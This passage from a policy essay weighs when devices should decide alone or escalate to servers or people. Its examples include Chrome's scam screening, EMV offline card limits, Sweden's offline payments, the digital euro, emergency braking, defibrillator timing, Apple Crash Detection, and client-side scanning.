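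Google says that Chrome sends page text only if a site shows "high-confidence scam indicators", and that its servers neither keep the text nor use it to train models. Chrome applies a similar rule to a scam called ClickFix, which tricks people into copying and running a harmful command. If a copied command looks suspicious, Chrome removes personal information from it and sends the rest to Safe Browsing. Gangwar expects both features to raise privacy concerns. Users can't check what happens to the data on Google's servers.

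Apple's vouchers would have kept each photo's contents locked until about 30 had matched, but here a single false alarm reveals the content to the server. That may be acceptable for web pages, which mostly come from strangers and are often public. It is much harder to accept for end-to-end encrypted messages, because the device would have to send the server a readable copy of every message it flagged.

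### The cap set by missed cases

The server never receives the cases that the device clears, so the share of scams that the system catches is the share that the device escalates multiplied by the share of those that the server recognises. In the example, this is 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A perfect server would raise it only to 0.80, a gain of 40 scams. With the original server, escalating 90% of scams instead of 80% would raise it to 0.855, a gain of 95 scams.

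Pourmohamad and colleagues' tests show how low this cap can be. In May 2020 they opened 300 known phishing pages in the browser. Chrome's content model scored only 66% of them, and of those it flagged 14%. The device would therefore have escalated about 9% of the pages, and no server, however good, could have used this route to catch the rest. (In another sample of 100 pages from the same month, the model missed 96%.)

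Chrome still let through the 34% that received no score. The most common cause, in 37% of these scoring failures, was that the model had not loaded. In another 11%, Chrome failed to extract the features it needed from the page's structure. It gives up on extraction after 500 milliseconds, so an attacker can escape the check by filling a page with unnecessary elements.

In another experiment, the researchers set up harmless copies of a phishing site at hundreds of new addresses. They reported 315 of these directly to Google, and within a week desktop Chrome was blocking 310. They left the other 175 for Chrome's own detection to find, and desktop Chrome blocked 1. Google's servers could evidently recognise these sites once they were reported. The comparison is imperfect because the servers may give more weight to a direct report than to a signal from a browser, and all the sites imitated the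 same brand. But it suggests that the main weakness was in getting cases to the server rather than in how the server classified them.

Google accepted the findings in 2021 and said it was working on improvements. By April 2023, its blocklist included 10% of the uncloaked test sites after an hour and 51% after a week, although the researchers had not reported them. Most of the cloaked sites remained unblocked, as did every site that opened without a login form, such as those that first asked the visitor to scan a QR code. The models had apparently learned to detect login forms, so they didn't escalate scams that began differently. These tests predate Chrome's use of Gemini, which Google introduced partly to adapt to new tactics faster.

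A language model on the server doesn't remove the cap, because something simpler still has to select which pages it receives. Google's promise to send text only on high-confidence indicators protects privacy, but it makes it harder to achieve the high recall that Rubery described as the purpose of the device's models. A stricter trigger keeps more harmless pages on the device, but also more scams of unfamiliar kinds, which the server then never checks.

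Designers can raise the cap by escalating unfamiliar pages as well as suspicious ones, as Real Time Mode does for addresses, though this sends the server more data about harmless pages. They can also send the server a random sample of the pages that the device cleared, to find out what it misses. But missed scams are rare, so finding many of them takes a large sample. In the example, the device misses 200 scams among 9.95 million cleared pages, or about 1 in 50,000. A 1% sample would triple the number of pages sent to the server and find about two of the missed scams.

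User reports can reveal scams that the device missed, but only after someone has encountered them. In the 2023 tests, Google blocked none of the sites within the first 30 minutes. Google estimates that the average malicious site has disappeared by then.

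## Let the device decide small cases within central limits

Chrome needs a connection to get a verdict from Google. This is rarely a problem for somebody loading a web page, who is usually online already, but a shop still has customers waiting to pay when its network fails. A third view therefore lets the device decide by itself when little is at stake, as long as a central authority limits in advance how much the device can lose. A payment terminal that wrongly approves a €15 payment loses at most €15. If the authority also limits how many payments the terminal can approve before it next contacts the bank, the total loss is limited too. Supporters of this view therefore only have to show that the maximum loss is affordable, even if the device is inaccurate.

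The best-developed example is EMV, the chip-card standard named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa. A card payment involves the cardholder, the merchant, the bank that issued the card (the issuer) and the company that handles payments for the merchant (the acquirer). In an online payment, the terminal requests approval from the issuer, which can check the balance and whether someone has reported the card stolen. The standard also allows the terminal and the chip to approve or refuse a payment offline, using fixed rules, not a learned model. EMVCo's *EMV 4.4 Book 3 Application Specification* (2022) sets out those rules.

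### The floor limit and random checks

The terminal first runs a group of tests called terminal risk management. The simplest compares the payment with the floor limit, the amount at or above which a payment needs the issuer's approval. If the floor limit is 100, the terminal marks a payment of 100 for online authorization, but a payment of 99 can stay offline.

A customer could try to get round this by splitting a purchase of 120 into two payments of 60, so the terminal may keep a short log of approved payments and add the current amount to the most recent one from the same card. The total is then 120, and the terminal marks the second payment. Three payments of 40 would still pass, because the terminal adds only the latest entry and any two of them total 80, which is below 100. Some terminals also store a list of stolen card numbers. ID TECH's *Terminal risk management* notes that this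 list is necessary only for offline payments.

The terminal also picks some payments below the floor limit at random and sends them to the issuer. The card network chooses a target percentage, a maximum percentage and a threshold amount. Any payment below the threshold amount has the target percentage as its chance of selection. Between the threshold amount and the floor limit, the chance rises in a straight line towards the maximum:

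chance = target + (maximum − target) × (payment − threshold) / (floor limit − threshold)

Suppose the target is 10%, the maximum 50%, the threshold 20 and the floor limit 100. A payment of 60 lies halfway between 20 and 100, so its chance of going online is

10% + (50% − 10%) × (60 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 10% + 40% × 0.5 = 30%.

To apply this, the terminal draws a whole number from 1 to 99 and selects the payment if the number is 30 or less. (With 99 possible numbers instead of 100, the exact chance is 30.3%.)

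### Why random checks deter people who know the limit

If a floor limit is the only check, a thief who knows it is 100 can pay 99 in one shop after another, and no terminal will check the card with the bank. With random selection, a payment of any amount may be sent online. If each payment of 60 has a 30% chance of going online, the chance that five in a row escape is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, and the chance that ten do is under 3%.

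The bias towards larger amounts matters even more. With a flat 10% chance of a check, a thief would get through nine payments on average before the first one, so payments of 99 would bring in about 890. Under the biased rule, a payment of 99 has a nearly 50% chance of being checked, so the thief gets through about one and takes about 100 on average. The most profitable amount is now 20, which yields about 180 but takes nine purchases, each with a risk of getting caught at the till.

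This works only if the issuer already knows that the card is stolen. Otherwise the online check will probably approve the payment too. The issuer usually knows once the owner reports the theft, and the terminal only has to contact it. Catching fraud through random selection is therefore easier here than in web screening, where a random sample of cleared pages has to uncover scams that nobody knows about.

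### Counting payments since the last contact

Velocity checks limit how many transactions a card can make without contacting its issuer. The chip counts its transactions and stores the count at the last online one, so subtracting the stored count from the current count gives the number since then. The issuer can store two limits on the card, for example a lower limit of 3 and an upper limit of 6. From the fourth payment on, the terminal should try to go online, but a terminal without a connection may still accept the fourth, fifth and sixth. After that, the issuer may prefer to refuse any payment that cannot go online. The count restarts after a successful online payment in which the chip also verifies the issuer's reply.

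If the terminal can't read the counters, it treats both limits as exceeded. If the issuer hasn't put the limits on the card, the terminal skips the test.

The argument for delegation depends on a cap on total offline spending, which these limits provide. With a floor limit of 100 and an upper limit of 6, a thief with a genuine card could spend just under 600 offline, provided the issuer refuses payments beyond the upper limit. Without random selection or velocity checks, the floor limit would cap each payment but not the total.

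### From test results to a decision

The terminal records its findings in a list of 40 bits called the Terminal Verification Results. Each bit stands for one condition, such as "transaction exceeds floor limit", and the terminal sets it to 1 if the condition applies. It doesn't combine the bits into a score.

The terminal then decides what to do using three pairs of action codes, for denial, online and default. In each pair, the issuer's code is on the card and the acquirer's is in the terminal, and both have 40 bits in the same order as the results. The terminal first checks the denial codes, and if a condition has a 1 in the results and in either code, it refuses the payment without contacting anyone. Otherwise it checks the online codes the same way, and if it finds a match, it must ask the issuer. If it finds none, it proposes to approve the payment offline.

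The default codes matter when the terminal cannot go online. They determine, condition by condition, whether to refuse the payment or allow an offline approval, so a single terminal can fail open for one problem and closed for another. The minimum terminal codes that Visa (2017) published for the United States treat the tests described above as follows:

| Condition recorded | With a connection | Without a connection |
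|---|---|---|
| Payment reaches the floor limit | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
| Lower limit on offline payments exceeded | Ask the issuer | May approve |
| Upper limit on offline payments exceeded | Ask the issuer | Refuse |
| Selected at random | Ask the issuer | May approve |

A payment that the terminal only selected at random can therefore go ahead during a network failure if nothing else is wrong. The issuer's codes may be stricter, since a match in either code of a pair is enough to trigger the action.

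If an issuer leaves its codes off the card, the terminal acts as if the issuer's online and default codes were all 1s. It sends any payment with a recorded problem online and refuses it if there is no connection. A forged card could carry codes that are all 0s, which would never make the terminal send a payment online or refuse one. EMVCo therefore strongly recommends that acquirers set their own online and default codes to react if the terminal has not authenticated the card or if authentication fails.

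### How the card can overrule the terminal

The terminal's decision is only a proposal. To carry it out, the terminal requests a cryptogram, a short code that the chip computes with a secret key. There are separate cryptograms for approving a payment, sending it online for authorization and refusing it. The chip can return the one the terminal requested or a more cautious one.

| Terminal proposes | Card may return |
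|---|---|
| Approve offline | Approval, online request or refusal |
| Ask the issuer | Online request or refusal |
| Refuse | Refusal |

If the terminal proposes going online and the card responds by approving the payment, the terminal treats this as an error and ends the transaction. The card can still refuse a payment after the issuer has approved it online.

EMV Migration Forum's *Standardization of Terminology* (2013) describes the card's own controls as a way to act for the issuer and limit losses on payments below the floor limit. The issuer might, for example, cap the card's total offline spending, whereas the terminal's velocity check only counts payments. EMVCo leaves the details to each issuer. An offline approval must therefore satisfy both the acquirer's rules and the issuer's, and a badly configured terminal cannot make a card approve a payment that the issuer's rules forbid.

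### What a learned model could borrow

A fraud model on the terminal could be added to this system as one more test. A high score would set another bit, and the action codes would send the payment to the issuer. A low score would not clear any of the other bits, so the model could never cancel a check that the rules required. A wrong score would either cause a needless online request or leave the payment subject to the existing limits. The central authority could also adjust those limits without retraining the model.

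A classifier is less reliable than a payment terminal's rules. A terminal doesn't register 120 as 90, but a classifier makes errors at a rate that nobody knows exactly, and people can design inputs to cause them. A thief who knows the terminal's floor limit can stay below it but can't make a payment of 500 look like one of 50.

The cap is even harder to apply to classifiers. A floor limit works because the amount of a payment is roughly what a wrong approval would cost, and one party can repay another. A classifier's score for a photo doesn't measure the harm of a mistaken police report, and no authority can limit that harm to €100. Bounded delegation is a good argument for letting a device sort spam or approve a small purchase, but a weak one for letting it close accounts or report people.

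Even for payments, the cap limits only what a bank or merchant loses through a wrong approval, not what a customer loses through a wrong refusal. A refused payment of €30 could leave a patient without medicine. EMV allows the terminal and card to refuse a payment with no server or person involved, so it doesn't fully satisfy the principle that a device should never make a consequential decision alone. A stricter version would let the terminal and card approve small payments by themselves but require them to ask the issuer before refusing one, at least while there is a connection.

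### Zero floor limits

Delegation is less useful where terminals are almost always online. In the United States, Visa set the floor limit at zero, so terminals send every payment to the issuer. Visa said the country already had a fast and reliable network for authorizing magnetic-stripe cards, and that online-only terminals were much simpler to install and test. Most American cards also do not support offline approval.

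With a floor limit of zero, the first row of the table of conditions applies to every payment, and a terminal that loses its connection normally refuses them all. The merchant can still hand over the goods and send the authorization request once the network is back, which Visa calls deferred authorization. If the issuer then declines the payment, for instance because the account has too little money, the merchant bears the loss.

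Visa calls the exposure "typically small" without giving a figure, and suggests merchants estimate it from their usual rate of declined payments. If a shop accepted 400 payments averaging $50 during an outage, and issuers normally declined 2% of them, it would lose about $400. This assumes customers behave as usual, but some might spend more if they realised nobody was checking their accounts. Visa also advises merchants to watch for repeat purchases and their cumulative total, so a shop that defers authorization has to recreate some of the limits that an offline terminal applies automatically.

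### Sweden's return to offline cards

An online-only payment system leaves a country exposed if its networks fail for days. Sweden uses little cash, and in 2025 its central bank, the Riksbank, made offline card payments a priority because of the worsening security situation. Finextra's *Sweden's Riksbank works on offline payments in contingency planning for war outbreak* reported that such payments were limited at the time and unavailable with contactless cards or mobile wallets.

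The Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025) sets out an agreement with banks, card networks, acquirers and retailers so that people can still buy essentials (food, pharmacy products and fuel) during disruptions of up to seven days. The card networks were to set a floor limit of at least 2,000 kronor, or about €200, for shops selling these goods. Each card also needs an offline limit that covers at least a household's essential purchases for a week, and this limit resets when the card next completes an online authorization.

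Terminals must always try to go online first. The original EMV arrangement let small payments routinely stay offline, but here the chip decides only when the terminal can't reach the issuer. The Riksbank's *Offline payments* explains that the customer inserts the card and enters a PIN, the chip approves the purchase up to its limit, and the terminal stores the payment until the connection returns.

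The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) announced that the expanded system had started on July 1, 2026, with seven card issuers as well as Visa and Mastercard. The system covers most of these issuers' cards for people aged 18 or over. The Riksbank is also investigating an offline version of Swish, a Swedish payment service.

Unlike in the American arrangement, the issuer bears the risk of payments within the floor limit. It accepts some fraud because it cannot block a stolen card during an outage, although the thief would also need the PIN. It also accepts credit losses because it cannot check whether the account has enough money, so the agreement excludes customers who can't get overdrafts. The largest such group is people under 18, but adults whom banks consider poor credit risks would also need cash or someone else's card to buy food during an outage.

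The central limits also take time to reach the devices, because each card stores its offline limit in its chip. For cards already in circulation, issuers have to send an update to the chip or replace the card. A central authority that found it had set the limit too high would face the same delay in lowering it.

### Money that settles on the device

The offline version of the digital euro, the electronic cash that the European Central Bank (ECB) is planning, would delegate more to devices than Sweden's offline card payments do. In Sweden, the issuer still has to take the money from the customer's account after an offline payment, whereas digital euro devices would complete the payment themselves. GeekRadar's *The digital euro’s offline test comes down to the second payment* (2026) describes someone who receives five euros by holding two phones together and then pays a third person before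 any of the phones reconnects. A protected chip called a secure element would reduce the payer's balance and raise the recipient's.

The Brussels Times' *EU edges closer to digital euro with 2027 pilot plans revealed* (2026) reports that a digital euro pilot with 36 payment providers is due to start in the second half of 2027. The law is still being negotiated, and euro-area leaders want agreement by the end of 2026.

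Central authorities would again set the limits. The text that the European Parliament's economic committee (2026) adopted in June would let the European Commission cap the size of an offline payment and the amount a device may hold. In a severe disruption, the Commission could raise the limits for up to three months at a time, and it would have to decide on any request to do so within 48 hours. Phones that were already offline would presumably not get the new limits until they reconnected. The Council of the EU's *Presidency discussion note on offline transaction limits* (2025) proposed letting countries ask for lower limits if they had evidence of a higher risk of money laundering. Payment providers would have to make sure that their customers' devices applied the limits.

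A cap that the device enforces works only while the device remains secure. *Objectives and Design Principles in Offline Payments with Central Bank Digital Currency* (Guiraud, Tundis and Winstel, 2025) lists protection against the device's owner as one of three main aims, because an owner could profit by spending the same money twice. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2025) asked for an expert opinion on whether this was conceivable, given that attackers had already broken into secure hardware. A holding limit of, say, €500 would not cap the loss if someone broke the chip, because they could spend the same €500 repeatedly in payments that each stayed within the transaction limit.

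When a bank card is stolen, the issuer can stop the fraud at the next online contact. *Digital Euro* (2026) points out that the system could detect double spending only when someone converted offline money back into an ordinary balance or cash. By then the copied money might have passed through several honest people's phones. *Digital Euro* also notes that the ECB had not settled who would bear the loss. The Parliament's text requires the ECB to take technical measures that aim to make double spending no more common than the counterfeiting of cash, but it does not set a maximum loss in euros.

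## Let the device act alone when delay does the harm

The caps on offline payments work because a bank can afford to lose a few hundred euros, but a similar cap can't protect a pedestrian in front of a moving car. If the car had to ask a server before braking, it might hit the pedestrian before the reply arrived, just as if it had decided not to brake. A universal ban on local decisions would be unsafe because, in a few settings, a device can act in time only if it acts alone.

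### The time budget of an emergency stop

A car at 100 km/h travels 5.6 metres in 200 milliseconds, about the time a fast server might take to reply, and 55.6 metres in 2 seconds.

If the brakes slow the car by 8 metres per second every second, which is realistic on a dry road, the car needs 27.8² / (2 × 8), or about 48 metres, to stop. If it travels d metres past the point 48 metres from an obstacle before braking, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × d) metres per second, up to a maximum of 100 km/h.

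| Delay before braking | Distance covered while waiting | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | No impact |
| 200 milliseconds | 5.6 m | 34 km/h |
| 600 milliseconds | 16.7 m | 59 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 55.6 m | 100 km/h |

A car that starts braking 200 milliseconds late uses up only 12% of its stopping distance in that time, but it is still moving at a third of its original speed when it reaches the point where it would otherwise have stopped. This is because a braking car loses more speed with each metre as it slows down. The fastest cloud checks in Broyde and Joshi's chatbot tests took about 600 milliseconds.

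Having the car ask earlier, at 54 metres instead of 48, would work for a line of stationary traffic on a straight road, but not for a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

### Emergency braking

An automatic emergency braking system detects an imminent collision and applies the brakes itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that 20 carmakers have fulfilled a voluntary commitment to fit these systems to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, separately adopted a stricter federal standard, FMVSS 127, in 2024.

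The eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* includes a test in which a child-sized dummy walks at 5 km/h from behind two parked cars into the path of a car travelling at up to 50 km/h. The edge of the parked cars can be as little as 2.2 metres from the middle of that path, a distance the dummy walks in 1.6 seconds. At 50 km/h, the car covers 22 metres in that time and needs 12 of them to stop. This leaves about 10 metres, or 0.7 seconds, to detect the dummy and bring the brakes to full force. A 600-millisecond server check would use up nearly all of that time.

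The driver couldn't review the decision in time either. Other tests in the standard simulate a driver who presses the brake pedal one second after the warning. The car must avoid hitting a stationary car at speeds up to 100 km/h with the driver's braking and up to 80 km/h without it.

The standard also tests for false activation in two scenarios at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover holes in road works, which reflects radar but is safe to cross. In the other, it passes between two stationary cars 4.5 metres apart. The system fails if it adds 0.25 g or more to any braking by the driver. That threshold is a little under a third of the full braking assumed above.

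Two scenes can't establish how often a car brakes unnecessarily in ordinary traffic. Testers run them in daylight, in dry weather and away from overhead structures, so a car that braked for bridges or road signs could still pass. A fault that occurs once in 50,000 kilometres would almost certainly not show up in a few runs.

According to Automotive News' *New AEB rule will cause more phantom braking automakers say* (2024), Honda, Nissan, Stellantis, Volkswagen, the supplier Bosch and several trade groups said the standard would make false braking, often called phantom braking, more common because of its high test speeds and strict requirements. This is plausible because a car must brake earlier at higher speeds to stop without contact. It must start braking v / 2a seconds before it would reach the obstacle, where v is its speed and a is its deceleration. At 40 km/h that is 0.7 seconds, and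 at 80 km/h it is 1.4. In the extra time, the car ahead may turn off or the driver may steer round it, so earlier braking will more often prove unnecessary.

But this was a forecast by companies that would have to pay for better sensors. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) granted parts of the industry's petitions, clarifying the warning signals and correcting an error in the hidden-child test, but kept the requirement to avoid contact.

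On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. Its *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* says that in preliminary tests, 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The proposal isn't final, and the agency has asked for data on false braking and the dangers of unexpected braking. In *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, Perez (2026) quotes the campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which called the delay unnecessary. The group found it odd that the government was also speeding up the deployment of driverless cars, which use automatic braking too.

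The administrator of NHTSA said existing systems prevent "countless crashes", but the announcement included no figure for that benefit or for the harm from phantom braking. The strong argument for letting the car brake alone is therefore that there is so little time to act. The best sensitivity is still unknown.

### When a needless stop injures someone

A mistaken stop can cause harm, depending on the car behind and how long the braking lasts, even though the driver can accelerate again.

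Suppose a second car follows one second behind at 100 km/h, a gap of 27.8 metres, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react. If the first car brakes at full force for half a second and then releases, it loses about 14 km/h, and the gap shrinks by about 5 metres before the second driver reacts. If the first car brakes to a standstill, the second car travels 41.7 metres before its driver brakes, so it hits the first car even if it then brakes equally hard.

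The false-activation tests in FMVSS 127 limit peak braking force but set no separate limit on duration, so false braking is limited only if the system releases the brakes quickly.

### Defibrillators that waited longer

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) is a device in the patient's chest that monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms with a burst of small electrical pulses (antitachycardia pacing) or a shock. Its basic rule is to act when the heart rate stays above a programmed limit for a programmed time. Many patients lose consciousness during the worst of these rhythms and can die within minutes without treatment, so the device has to act before a doctor could step in.

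For years, doctors assumed that an implantable defibrillator should act almost at once. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* explains that they set low heart-rate limits and short delays to prevent sudden death, and accepted that this would cause more needless shocks.

The MADIT-RIT trial tested this assumption on 1,500 patients at high risk of a dangerous heart rhythm but with no history of one. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the design. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to one of three settings, which differed in how long the device waited before treating a given heart rate, measured in beats per minute (bpm).

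| Setting | 170–199 bpm | 200–249 bpm | 250 bpm or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 seconds | 1 second | 1 second |
| High-rate | Monitor only | 2.5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| Delayed | 60 seconds | 12 seconds | 2.5 seconds |

The main outcome was inappropriate therapy, which means treatment for a fast rhythm that didn't start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers.

| Outcome | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
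|---|---|---|---|
| Any inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Death | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

Both new settings cut inappropriate therapy by at least three quarters, and patients fainted no more often. Deaths fell by about half in the high-rate group, from about 34 among 514 patients to 16 among 500. The fall in the delayed group was smaller and could more easily have been due to chance (p = 0.06).

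Appropriate therapy also fell. Under the conventional setting, the device often identified a ventricular rhythm correctly and treated it, although many of the slower ones would have stopped by themselves. Waiting prevented those treatments, whereas identifying the rhythm more accurately would not have.

It is less clear why fewer people died. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AHA*, the researchers suggested that fewer inappropriate shocks might have reduced damage to the heart muscle, but cautioned that the number of deaths was small. The difference in inappropriate shocks was also small and not statistically significant. Most of the reduction in therapy was in pacing, which doctors had considered gentler than shocks. American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) mentions another trial in which pacing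 showed a trend towards higher mortality than shocks. *Mortality reduction in relation to implantable cardioverter defibrillator* (2014), a later analysis of the same patients, still said the cause had not been fully evaluated.

Shocks can do harm. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports that they are painful and can cause anxiety or set off a new dangerous rhythm. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* cites an analysis of an earlier trial, MADIT II, that linked inappropriate shocks to a doubled risk of death. Sicker patients may receive more of these shocks, so the link doesn't prove that the shocks raised the risk. Still, nobody can undo a shock, and a device's makers can't assume that its milder action is safe to use freely.

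Other studies support waiting. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* describes ADVANCE III, a randomised trial that compared devices that acted once 18 of 24 beats were fast with devices that waited for 30 of 40. At 200 beats per minute, this raises the minimum wait from about 5 seconds to 9. Patients with the longer wait had fewer inappropriate shocks and fainted no more often. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* reports on a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only heart rates above 220. About 2% a year received inappropriate therapy, and the researchers attributed no deaths to the setting, but the registry had no comparison group.

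### A phone that calls for help

Apple's Crash Detection uses measurements from a phone or watch, including motion and sound, to recognise a severe car crash, then calls the emergency services if the owner doesn't respond. In June 2026, firefighters in Eugene, Oregon, rescued a driver trapped on a steep embankment after the driver's watch alerted 911, according to KLCC's *Smartwatch crash detection leads to rescue on steep embankment in South Eugene* (2026). Requiring the owner's permission would make the feature fail when it matters most, because an unconscious person can't give it.

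The owner can still prevent the call. Apple says the device sounds an alarm and displays an alert for 10 seconds, during which the owner can call for help or dismiss it. If the owner doesn't respond, a louder 30-second countdown begins, with strong vibration and, on the phone, flashing lights. When the countdown ends, the device calls the emergency services and plays a recorded message with its location.

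When Apple launched the feature in 2022, the whole sequence took 20 seconds. The Colorado Sun reported that dispatchers in Summit County, Colorado, received 71 automatic calls from four ski areas in one weekend that December, and none involved an emergency. The devices had mistaken falls and sudden stops for car crashes. Automatic crash notifications in the county rose from 111 in November to 524 in January, according to The Denver Gazette's *Apple crash alerts from skiers frustrate 911 teams*.

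Some of the calls were useful. Dispatchers fielded at least 30 from Mt. Bachelor in Oregon, two of which involved injured people, according to Blue Mountain Eagle's *Oops. Mt. Bachelor skiers make faulty 911 calls*. In Vail, two phones called at the same moment after a real car crash.

The cancel window failed on the slopes because many skiers, according to Android Authority, didn't notice the alarm's sounds and vibrations under several layers of clothing. The phone can't distinguish an unconscious owner from one who is skiing with the phone deep in a pocket, so it calls whenever the owner doesn't respond.

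A mistaken call barely inconveniences the owner, but it takes up a dispatcher's time. Summit County's dispatchers called every number back, and if nobody answered, a deputy asked ski patrollers to check the location. Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* described a Minnesota county with a single dispatcher on duty, where officials estimated that false calls had taken nearly 30 hours of work. Because dispatchers answer calls in the order they arrive, a false one can delay help for someone who needs it and has no way to cancel the false call.

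Apple responded with three software updates between November 2022 and March 2023 but gave no details of what the latest one changed, according to MacRumors' *iOS 16.4 Further Optimizes iPhone 14's Crash Detection After False 911 Calls* (2023). MacRumors' *Apple Directs Users Not to Hang Up on Operators* (2023) reports that Apple also sent four employees to watch the Summit County dispatchers at work. Apple later lengthened the second countdown from 10 seconds to 30. The extra 20 seconds add little to an unconscious driver's wait for an ambulance, but they double the time everyone else has to stop a false call.

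### Safeguards in place of escalation

A device that acts alone needs a short list of permitted actions. A car's emergency system may brake, an implanted defibrillator may pace or shock, and a phone's crash detector may call for help. The crash detector could probably also report its owner's dangerous driving to an insurer, but nobody would be hurt if that report waited a day, so the emergency doesn't justify letting the phone send it alone. Crash detection is close to escalation, because the phone only places the call and a dispatcher decides whether to send anyone.

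Of those protections, a confirmation delay is the best tested. It works when real emergencies last longer than false ones, as in MADIT-RIT, where the device kept checking the heart rhythm while it waited. An emergency braking system can wait only a fraction of a second to confirm.

A cancel window depends on a person who is conscious, notices the alarm and understands it. It also gives the owner power over other people's safety. Owners can switch Crash Detection off, but FMVSS 127 generally forbids carmakers from providing a switch that disables emergency braking. The standard makes exceptions for police vehicles and for uses such as towing, and otherwise the system must return to its normal mode each time the driver starts the car. The restriction makes sense if the person in danger is a pedestrian, who had no say in the driver's choice.

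Testing before release has to cover the places where people will use the device, as well as the emergencies it was built for. Apple said it had validated its algorithms on extensive real and simulated car crashes. Those tests could show whether the phone recognises a crash, but they provided little evidence of how often a skier's fall resembles one.

When a device acts alone, the nearest substitute for a second opinion is to review its decisions afterward. This comes too late for the person affected, but it can correct the rule for everyone else if somebody collects the cases. Summit County's dispatchers could tell Apple about its errors because each one reached them as a phone call. Phantom braking often leaves no evidence beyond an annoyed driver, and FMVSS 127 itself doesn't require carmakers to count or report it.

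The correction then has to reach devices already in use. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* points out that far more patients have ICDs from before the trials than receive a new one in any year. These patients can benefit from the findings only after their doctors reprogram the devices.

### Which deadlines are real

Delay justifies letting a device act alone only if serious harm is likely before a second opinion could arrive and the device has no harmless way to pause. Emergency braking meets both conditions. So does treatment of the fastest heart rhythms, for which even the cautious settings in the MADIT-RIT trial allowed a delay of only 2.5 seconds.

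Implantable defibrillators used to treat heart rates between 170 and 199 beats per minute after 2.5 seconds, on the assumption that they couldn't wait longer. A trial then showed that they could wait 60 seconds, which leaves time to involve a person. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* proposes a phone app through which patients could confirm or hold the therapy. The device would still need authority to act without a reply, because a patient who faints can't answer, but the case for excluding conscious patients from the decision is weak.

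Crash Detection doesn't have a strict latency limit either. The phone waits up to 40 seconds before calling emergency services, and it needs a connection to make the call. During the wait, it could send its readings to a server, which might detect that dozens of phones on the same ski slope had reported car crashes that morning. Apple processes the sensor data on the device and discards it unless the owner agrees to share it. This protects the owner's privacy, which is a good reason to process the data locally even though speed doesn't require it.

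Speed is sometimes only a convenience. The small medical-imaging model described earlier took 14 milliseconds to return a result, and its cloud counterpart took 450. A car on a motorway would travel 12 metres in the extra time, but the delay doesn't matter for a scan that a doctor will read later. Google moved its scam-detection model from Chrome to its servers, which suggests that the earlier design hadn't depended on an instant answer from the device. A local model may also save its operator the cost of running a server, which is a good reason to use it as a prefilter but not to let it decide alone.

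Card payments are a closer case, because a customer at a till can wait a few seconds for the issuer's answer but not an hour. A police report or an account closure rarely has to happen within seconds. Urgent danger, such as ongoing child abuse, is a reason to put the case at the front of a reviewer's queue. Skipping the reviewer would save only a few minutes, which is much less than the time police need to act on the report.

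## Let the device warn its owner and report to no one

Apple's photo scan and Chrome's phishing check both send information about the owner to a company when a test on the device gives a certain result. Opponents consider the reporting channel itself harmful, because they think a phone that can report its owner is a surveillance tool and a high match threshold only makes the reports rarer. They would let the device warn its owner but tell nobody else. The owner would then make the decision instead of a reviewer, which still meets the cautious principle's requirement that a person decide.

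### Searching everyone's phone

In *Bugs in our Pockets* (2021), published two months after Apple announced its plan, Abelson, Anderson and twelve colleagues, including the encryption pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argue against reporting. They note that antivirus programs and ad blockers also examine what is on a device, but for the owner's benefit, while client-side scanning looks for evidence against the owner. They consider it mass wiretapping because it would run on every device, without a warrant or a suspect.

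A program on the phone could examine photos, notes and drafts that the owner never meant to send anywhere, while a scan on a server can examine only what people upload. Apple planned to check only photos being uploaded to iCloud, but Abelson and colleagues argue that a small change to the software could remove this limit.

They also argue that democracies protect people partly by making searches expensive. The average American wiretap cost $119,000 in 2020, so investigators have to choose their suspects carefully. But once a scanner is on a billion phones, searching them all for one more picture costs almost nothing.

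A match threshold protects people from the program's errors, but this objection would hold even if the program made no mistakes. Abelson and colleagues warn, as Parsons does, that governments could press Apple to lower the threshold.

### How the list of targets could grow

Abelson and colleagues expect the list of targets to grow in steps that each seem reasonable. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children also looks for missing children, so it might ask for face recognition. Courts might require phones to block intimate pictures shared without consent, and copyright owners might then sue to have pirated material blocked. In 2020, EU governments were already discussing terrorism and organised crime alongside child abuse.

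A phone without a scanner is meaningfully safer than one with a scanner, even though Apple can install almost any software with an update. According to Abelson and colleagues, the EU, the UK and Australia already have laws that let them order companies to redirect existing scanning techniques. Once a company has a scanner, it can no longer object to building one and can only argue about what it should look for.

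Their main precedent is Green Dam, a program that the Chinese government ordered for all new PCs in 2009 and presented as a pornography filter. It also searched for terms such as "Falun Gong", a banned spiritual movement, and reported any it found to the authorities. A flaw in its code let any website the user visited take control of the computer.

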